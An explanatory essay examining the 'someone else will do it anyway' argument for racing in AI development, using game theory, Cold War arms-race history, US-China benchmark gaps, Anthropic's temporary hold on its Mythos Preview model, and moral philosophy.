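# The "someone else will do it anyway" argument for racing ahead in AI, and whether fewer rivals or export controls weaken it

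## What the argument claims and who has used it

The "someone else will do it anyway" argument defends a risky act on the ground that a rival would do it if the speaker did not. Arms dealers and weapons scientists used it long before anyone applied it to computers. Companies and governments use it to justify building more capable AI systems quickly, or selling the means to build them. On this view, a party that held back would give up its position without preventing anything.

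Most of the examples come from two competitions. One is among frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The other is between the United States and China, which compete largely through their companies. Both competitions depend heavily on compute, the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run models. In 2017 emails that OpenAI (2024) published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that an academic lab had once been able to keep up with Google, but that the smallest computer cluster a group needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

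Entry costs on that scale keep the number of rivals low, and chips are physical goods that a government can stop at the border. An export control is a government rule that forbids supplying listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers, or requires a license to do so. The United States has applied such rules to advanced AI chips bound for China since 2022. High entry costs and controls on chips both matter because the argument assumes that a rival would do the same work, and that rival may not exist or may lack the chips.

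### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A rival is able and willing to take the step.
2. The rival would take it soon.
3. The result would be no better than if the speaker took the step, and might be worse.
4. Holding back would cost the speaker something that matters.

Therefore, the speaker concludes, taking the step is permissible or even required.

People rarely state all four premises, and the ones they leave out are often the weakest. Premise 1 requires that the rival, whether a company or a government, have both the chips and a plan to use them. "Soon" in premise 2 is a matter of degree. If the rival would get there two years later, holding back delays the outcome by two years, and the value of that delay depends on what people could do with the time. This is the counterfactual delay, the time by which one actor's restraint postpones an outcome when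 the others carry on. Premise 4 can be true without justifying the step, because the speaker's loss must also outweigh the step's danger.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the version of the argument that states use. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The case for racing to it assumes that someone can build AGI soon and that sole control of it would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to take control over everyone else. It also assumes that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. This is a case based on national self-interest. A *moral* case, they point out, must also assume that the world would be much better off if this particular country won. Speakers easily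 shift between the two because "we must not lose" can express either.

### Three claims that pull apart

In its simplest form, the argument is the replaceability claim that an act makes little difference because someone else would do the same thing if the actor did not. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, gave a pure example when he left Google in May 2023. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he took comfort in "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Just before this remark in the original New York Times article, reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, Hinton admits that a part of him regrets his life's work. His remark, which he guardedly calls an "excuse", bears only on how much blame one person deserves. He doesn't suggest in it that he was safer than another researcher would have been, or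 that Google would have lost its place if he had abstained.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different claim on September 8, 2026, at an event hosted by the news outlet Breitbart (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). This is the competitive-loss claim, that an actor who held back would lose its position because rivals would not hold back. The argument has become standard in both parties in Washington. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who in May 2025 opposed European-style regulation as a handicap against China, and Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere.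 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the trade-off most openly, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people intend.

Frontier labs tend to prefer the safer-hands claim, that since someone will do it, it is better for the speaker to do it than a less careful rival. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the company's existence "a calculated bet", on the reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The safer-hands claim needs the strong form of premise 3, that the rival's version would be worse by enough to outweigh whatever danger the speaker adds by taking part.

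Sam Altman combined two of the claims when he proposed what became OpenAI. On May 25, 2015, Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway," he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." His email is a court exhibit and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. In it, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and promised to support regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably "worth a conversation."

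Taken strictly, though, the replaceability claim undercuts the other two. If the outcome is the same whoever acts, the world gains nothing from the speaker acting instead of someone else. The speaker may still gain a salary, a profit or a place in history, but those are private reasons and have to be defended as such. It is contradictory to claim both that it makes no difference whether "we" do this and that it would be a disaster if "they" did it first.

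Altman's email avoids the contradiction by treating the arrival of AI as fixed and the identity of its first builder as open. That position is coherent, but anyone who thinks a new organization can change who builds AI first has accepted that single actors make a difference. They cannot then take for granted that single actors have no effect on when AI is built or how many competitors there are. OpenAI's launch in December 2015 gave Google one more competitor, and by OpenAI's account, Musk started a competing company, xAI, in March 2023. Each new entrant also gives the existing labs another "someone else" to cite.

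The argument keeps the same form when the rival changes. In 2015 Altman's rival was Google. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's AI plans to Sutskever and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, commenting that China "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this was perhaps another reason to change OpenAI's course. Nine years later Bessent's rival was also China. Export controls can do nothing about an American rival like Google but possibly a good deal about a foreign one like China, so a speaker who cites both kinds in one speech is making two arguments that need separate answers.

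Different evidence would also defeat each claim. Hinton's consolation fails if nobody else was close to doing the same work. Bessent's claim fails if coming second is survivable. Arbel and Tokson believe it is, arguing that AI knowledge leaks so fast that a lead brings only brief rewards. The safer-hands claim fails if competition makes the careful developer behave like the careless one. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, said this had happened and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", as Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning but thought the company was "trying its best", which could be true whether or not the safer-hands claim is right.

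### Two games with different advice

Premise 4 covers only the case in which the speaker holds back and the rival does not. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, also covers the other cases. Suppose the speaker and the rival can each hold back or race. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the speaker's payoff and the second is the rival's. Higher numbers are better. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

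| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Speaker races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival restrains itself, the speaker gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If the rival races, the speaker gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Racing is better by one point either way, so the speaker does not need to know what the rival will do. Game theorists call such a move dominant. The rival faces the same payoffs, so it races too, and both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual objection to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The objection is that states might all be better off under a mutual halt, but each would have reason to break it.

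Swapping two of the numbers, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, produces an assurance game. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Speaker races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The speaker does best by matching the rival, since racing against a rival that races yields 1 rather than 0, and holding back when the rival holds back yields 4 rather than 3. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable outcomes, because neither player gains by changing course alone. The speaker's better choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, restraint yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so with these payoffs restraint is better once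 *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for every value of *p*.

Racing alone can be worth less than a mutual halt because the winner of an AI race might build something it cannot control. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives a small example in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Each player who builds loses one unit, and a lone builder takes ten from the other player, but any building carries a 50 percent chance that both lose ten instead. Building alone then has an expected value of −1, against 0 if nobody builds. If the other side is building, joining in brings −6 and abstaining −10, so the best move is to copy the rival. If the chance of disaster is very small, the example becomes an ordinary arms race; if it is very large, nobody should build, whatever the rival does.

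The 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a more general version. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that whoever builds first causes one. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and if neither side builds, each gets zero. When *q* rises above *W*/(*W* + *D*), building alone is worth less than zero, and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. The switch comes at a 10 percent risk for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent for someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad. These are the players' own estimates, so a leader who considers the danger negligible will still see a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues, using a different model of two states, also find conditions under which a race is the only stable outcome and others,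 which they call the world of "Trust", in which a mutual pause is stable as well.

Bessent's "because" gives a real reason to race if the situation is an assurance game, in which the United States should race if China does and stop if China stops. It gives no reason in a prisoner's dilemma, since the United States should then race even if China pauses. Asking a speaker what should happen if the rival stopped therefore helps show which game they have in mind. In November 2026 Bessent described a US-China dialogue on advanced AI that covers model testing and serious incidents but, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), includes no commitment to slow development. This doesn't settle whether he thinks the United States should stop if China did.

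A third possibility is that the speaker does not want mutual restraint. Game theorists call the game Deadlock when both players prefer a race to a joint halt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each round has this form, since each player gets 2 if both cut corners on safety and 1 if neither does. The players do better by both staying safe only when the accumulated risk over the whole race passes about 13 percent. An actor in a Deadlock would reject an enforceable agreement that an actor in either of the other two games should welcome. By that test, the labs' record is mixed. Axios found AI executives and researchers urging governments and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, while Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside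 audits.

The fact that people are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. Whether this helps any of the cities depends on what is inside the horses. Earlier, in Time, Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints on the theory that Bob might sprint less carefully. The sprinter may be right about Bob and still break the ice. The sprinter's choice also affects Bob's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its opponent were certain to race regardless, because they consider that unrealistic. They argue that one side's racing persuades the other that it has to race too.

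### The order of questions

Five questions help to judge a claim of this kind. The first is which step the speaker means and who else has both the means and the intention to take it, since "it" and "someone" are often vague. If such a rival exists, the second is when it would act without the speaker's example or help, which gives the counterfactual delay. The third is whether the result would differ with the rival in charge, and for whom. The fourth is how the speaker's loss from holding back compares with the danger of the step and the likelihood that the speaker's racing provokes the rival's. The fifth is whether a market with few competitors, an export control, or a common rule (a limit that binds every competitor, by law or by enforceable agreement) might restrict what the rival can do. This order saves effort, because a claim that names a rival without the necessary chips fails before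 anyone has to decide whose values are better.

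## Checking whether a rival would do it, and how soon

The first two premises are predictions about a rival. The person making them usually cannot see inside the rival's laboratories, and often wants to go ahead whatever the rival does. For past arms races, historians can compare such predictions with what the rival was doing, because spies, defectors and opened archives have since revealed it. Four American decisions allow that comparison.

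### Four arms races, seen from the other side

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany when Hitler took power, made the first effective case for an American atomic bomb. German chemists had split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and Szilard saw that this might make an explosive chain reaction possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Szilard had helped draft. The letter gave two pieces of evidence about Germany. The country had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and its physicists were repeating American experiments in Berlin.

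The fear was reasonable, because Germany had a uranium project by that September. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the project shrank to small reactor experiments. The United States began building its bomb factories at about the same time. American investigators didn't find firm proof of the German failure until November 1944, among papers in Strasbourg, two years after the belief behind the American project had become outdated.

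Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 convinced that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, according to Digital Commonwealth, an online archive that holds an interview with him. He recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* that he disliked the work but could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned near the end of 1944 that they had given up long before, he decided that his presence "was no longer justified" and went back to England. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds at that point. The German threat no longer justified the others' work either, but the project had acquired new justifications, including the war with Japan.

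If the United States had stopped its bomb project in 1942, Germany would still have had no bomb when it surrendered in May 1945. Officials in Washington could not have known this in 1942, but they knew by the end of 1944. A halt then would have prevented the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945. It would probably also have delayed the first Soviet bomb, which was tested in 1949 and closely followed an American design that Soviet spies had obtained.

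During the "missile gap", the United States believed it was behind the Soviet Union in missiles when it was ahead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The next year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1961, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number seems to have been four, and the United States had several times as many. It would have lost nothing by waiting a year for better photographs. Instead, Kennedy's government sped up its missile program and kept building after analysts cut the estimate, until the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.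 The Soviet Union built a comparable force later in the decade. Historians still argue over how much the American build-up contributed to the Soviet one.

The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb when the United States debated whether to build one. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program. Most members responded to the argument that the Soviets might build the bomb anyway by saying that an American program would not deter them, and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon, since outsiders could detect a test. President Harry Truman overruled the committee in January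 1950.

Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb of a different design in August 1953 and a true equivalent of the American device in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped build both Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have pressed on whatever the Americans did, and would have taken their restraint for a trick or weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for evidence of Soviet progress and still caught up in time. Both can be right, because Sakharov's testimony supports premise 1, that the rival was willing, while York's argument undermines premise 4, that the United States would have lost something that mattered by holding back.

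Of the four cases, the United States held back only on biological weapons. Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and his officials knew little about the Soviet program. They reasoned that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson also argued that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

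The Soviet Union did build biological weapons, on a huge scale, and American restraint did not delay it. But the United States lost little, because it did not need the weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had a secret program too, so they raced against the United States even though it had stopped.

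In both the German and the missile cases, officials had some evidence of what the rival could do and mistook it for evidence of what the rival was doing. Szilard's evidence was good for 1939, but a project with more than 100,000 workers had no procedure for stopping if that evidence became outdated. Anyone who cites a rival should be able to say when their information dates from and what would change their mind.

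### How far apart AI developers are

AI developers are easier to watch than bomb laboratories because most sell access to their models, and anyone can test what they sell. Testers usually report a follower's lag as the number of months since the leader had a model as good as the follower's latest. Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

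The lags among the leading American labs are short. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on February 19, 2026. OpenAI reached nearly the same level two weeks later with GPT-5.4, and Anthropic did so eight weeks after Google's release with Claude Opus 4.7. Google's previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, had led from November 2025 until OpenAI passed it just over three weeks later. Anthropic passed it after eleven weeks. Meta was about two months behind Anthropic in April. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact order means little, but the data support a lab's claim that another American company would have a similar general-purpose model within three months.

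Whether the same holds for China is more disputed, and four sources address it. Epoch has tracked the gap since 2023. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and another Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). NDTV reports a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In November, a commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* used Epoch's index to date the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

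| Tester | Models compared | Lag behind the US frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | All leading Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills |
| UK AISI, reported by NDTV, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
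| Reply to Abu Baker, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6 months |

CAISI scores models as one might score a school exam in which pupils answer different questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated all the abilities together using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, fitted a trend line for each country, and measured the gap between the lines in months.

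The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, its V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI, which committed to its tests before seeing the results, put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one competition mathematics test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but on a private test of translating programs between computer languages, they scored 44 percent and 78 percent. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, which is a reason to give the private test more weight.

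A gap in percentage points can make a rival look closer than it is. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. When both countries' models score near the top of a scale, a few points may represent many months of work.

Even with the tests fixed, the number of months depends on how one counts. Labs release models in jumps, so a follower's model seldom matches an earlier leading model exactly. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that one can count from the leading model just above it, from the one just below it, or between smooth trend lines, and recommends the trend lines. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, but more than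 eight months behind GPT-5, which scored slightly lower. A follower can also need more time to reach the leader's present level than its lag in months suggests. By Epoch's average, open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, trailed by four months and 8 points in early 2026, but OpenAI had needed more than eight months to gain about that many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A claim that "China already has this" has to be checked for the specific ability, because one strong release can make the overall gap look closed when the model has caught up in only some areas. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best public American models at building web pages in the rankings of the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said Washington could no longer take comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month gap. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK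 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind in attacking computer systems. In 41 attempts to write an attack on a web browser's code engine, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times.

By late November the forecasts had changed again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap might grow to nine months under tighter chip rules and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Together, the estimates put Chinese developers roughly four to nine months behind on general ability. Abu Baker infers from a gap of this kind that American labs could slow down for a month without losing the lead to China, which seems right for a slowdown of that length.

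The usual estimates leave out whether the rival is *trying* to take the same step. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He said they want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government services, and that the industry as a whole has concentrated on cheap, efficient models. He also noted that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about building AGI. So China is a likely "someone else" to build a better coding model, but a less certain one to make an all-out attempt at superintelligence, at least while its government holds to that policy.

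### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model it could have sold, which makes it possible to see what its rivals did. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the company's most capable at the time and was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on April 7, Anthropic ruled out a general release. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less risky model. Willison thought the extra time for defenders was "a reasonable trade-off".

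In the meantime, Anthropic gave defenders access to the model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct competitor, among the first partners, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Mythos Preview had by then found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and the partners were to find and repair more before attackers had equally good tools.

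The hold lasted nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic had therefore delayed a release without stopping development.

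OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CAISI later tested both models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview scored 80 percent on a program-translation test and GPT-5.5 scored 78, while GPT-5.5 led by 71 to 66 on a set of security puzzles. Both differences could be due to chance. Training a frontier model takes longer than sixteen days, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before it heard of Mythos. But GPT-5.5 had not caught up at writing working attacks, the ability that most worried Anthropic, where it scored 41 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.

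By late July, UK AISI and CAISI knew of four publicly released closed models (models whose developers keep the parameters private) that had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The best of them succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 succeeded in one out of ten. Moonshot planned to publish K3's parameters on July 27, less than sixteen weeks after the Mythos announcement. Once a model can be downloaded, no company can restrict it again. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small and badly protected targets.

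OpenAI's sixteen days give the replaceability claim some support, but defenders did get a head start for the most dangerous skill, which was the one Anthropic had acted on. The evidence against the competitive-loss claim is stronger. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5 outscored the competing OpenAI and Google DeepMind models on every benchmark when it came out in June, so the company had kept its place despite nine weeks of restraint. This restraint was mild, though, because Anthropic kept training models and charged partners for using the preview beyond the free credits. A lab that stopped training for nine weeks would have risked more.

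### Working out the delay

The counterfactual delay is often longer than the lag of the nearest rival, because the nearest rival may not take the step. Put the rivals in the order in which they could act. Suppose that rival *i* could take the step after *tᵢ* months and, if nobody has taken it by then, does so with probability *pᵢ*. If none of them acts, somebody does at month *T*. With three rivals, the expected delay is

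*E* = *p*₁*t*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂*t*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)*p*₃*t*₃ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)*T*.

This example uses invented numbers, chosen to resemble two close domestic competitors and a slower but determined foreign one. The first rival has a 50 percent chance of following after 3 months, the second a 50 percent chance after 6 months, and the third an 80 percent chance after 12 months. If none of them does, somebody takes the step at 24 months.

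| Who acts first | Month | Probability | Contribution to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rival | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 months |
| Second rival | 6 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 1.5 months |
| Third rival | 12 | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.4 months |
| Somebody else | 24 | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 | 1.2 months |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **6.6 months** |

A speaker who says "they would do it in three months" has an even chance of being right, but restraint delays it by 6.6 months on average. More than a third of that average delay comes from the third rival, whom the speaker did not mention.

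If the first two rivals both drop out, the expected delay rises from 6.6 months to 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 14.4 months. Removing only the first raises it to 10.2 months, and removing only the second raises it to 8.7. Removing both adds 7.8 months, which is more than the sum of the separate gains (3.6 + 2.1 = 5.7). When only one of these fast rivals is removed, the other may still act soon, so a measure that stops one achieves much less than a measure that stops both.

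The calculation assumes that each rival decides independently, but developers watch the same results, hire from the same pool of people and face the same investors. Suppose they respond to a common cause, so that whenever a less likely rival would act, a more likely one would too. The second rival then adds nothing to the first. The chance of a step at 3 months is still 50 percent, but the chance that it comes at 12 months is 30 percent, and the chance that it comes only at 24 is 20 percent. The expected delay rises to 9.9 months, even though each rival's own chance of acting is unchanged. Counting five labs that could take the step overstates how certain it is if all five would hesitate for the same reason.

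How much 6.6 months matters depends partly on the kind of technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Edison's early start with electricity didn't let anyone rule the world. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either has them or doesn't, whereas a country with the second-best stealth bombers still has stealth bombers. If AI is like electricity, a delay of some months does the speaker little harm. If it has a threshold like the bomb's, a few months could matter a great deal, but the essay argues that a mistake in aligning the system would also be hardest to correct in that case. People who call AI an ordinary technology when discussing safety, but a race when discussing delay, are relying on both assumptions at once.

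### How acting can create the rival

The calculation should use the chances that would apply if the speaker held back. But all the available data come from a world in which the speaker is racing, and that racing speeds the rival up.

Rivals in the early race for the atomic bomb learned from published research, from secrecy and from the bomb's use. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked his fellow physicists to keep their fission results secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and that April it published evidence that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Within days two Hamburg scientists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German army about a new explosive. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. Stalin kept his own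 project small until August 1945. After Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, he made it a national priority.

Proof that something is possible saves a competitor from spending years on a dead end and helps its engineers get money from their superiors. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also proves that such a model exists. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls Mythos Preview proof that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He was arguing for regulation in the United States, but officials in Beijing can also read the essay. No one has measured whether announcing Mythos Preview sped up any rival.

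Belief in a race leads to more spending. The United States restricted chips and chipmaking tools under the first Trump administration and again under Biden. Chan says these restrictions "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese state and turned its slow, decades-old effort to make its own chips into an urgent one. He considers the controls useful for now but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that one side's racing persuades the other to race applies especially here, because by Chan's account China's policymakers had been aiming at something else.

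Methods also leak from American labs to Chinese ones. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the abilities of Chinese models into two parts. One part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff, and the help that American models give to Chinese engineers. If American labs slowed down, that second part would grow more slowly too. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore want to know how large the gap would be after a slowdown, which today's lag does not show.

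There is still dispute over how much of Chinese labs' progress is borrowed from American models. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on those models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who also credit Chinese efficiency. Chan, too, thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Theft could matter more than distillation. In July a security start-up, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, and *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that a government's hackers could do far more. On that view, a lab with weak security that races to stay ahead of China is also advancing China's research.

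Suppose the first two rivals in the calculation owe some of their speed to the speaker's example and leaked methods, and that without these their chances would fall from 50 to 25 percent each. The expected delay then rises from 6.6 months to about 10. A speaker who estimates the rivals' chances from their present behavior would miss this difference, and would then cite the rivals' progress as proof that racing was right.

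Restraint can also speed a rival up. A competitor that sees the leader stop may see a chance to win, and researchers whom the leader lays off can take their knowledge to a competitor. Sakharov thought Stalin would have seen restraint as an opening. A large advantage in compute would reduce this risk. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one and concludes that slowing down looks feasible.

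In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a kind of pause that would test the prediction directly. One frontier lab stops its capability research on terms it sets itself and moves the staff to safety work and products, so that they do not leave for a competitor. If the other labs do not pause too, it starts training again. The lab would have lost some time but learned how its rivals behave when it is not racing them, which no benchmark can measure. Irving concedes that the evidence would be ambiguous and that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence. For example, a rival might continue for a few months only because it had already paid for its chips.

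## Deciding whether it matters who does it

If the speaker is right that the rival has the chips and would take the step next week, holding back would hardly delay it. It is still unclear whether the rival's readiness excuses the speaker. Philosophers argued over this question in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly about weapons. Economists later used real money and live mice to test the excuse in experiments on students.

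### When the rival would certainly act

Jonathan Glover examined the "someone else will do it anyway" argument in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else would otherwise do the work. Glover worried about how much this argument would excuse, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer, or as chief torturer for the South African police of the time. Few people would accept that defense from a torturer, yet Glover thought it very hard for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences to answer.

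According to the consequentialist defense, an act is wrong if it makes the world worse than the alternative would have, and here the alternative is the same weapon, finished on the same day by somebody else. Refusing protects none of the people the weapon might kill, but it costs the scientist a salary, and the scientist's family may bear much of that loss.

Bernard Williams had given the defense a stronger example two years earlier, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and his wife has to work to support the family. An older colleague can get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague adds that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will push the research forward faster. George can therefore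 argue both that someone else would do the work anyway and that it is safer in his hands.

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would tell George to accept and would find the decision easy. Williams thought George would be right to refuse, because each person is specially responsible for what he does rather than what others do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the central commitments of his life, and the utilitarian asks him to drop it whenever other people's plans make that useful. Williams thought George would lose his integrity by doing so.

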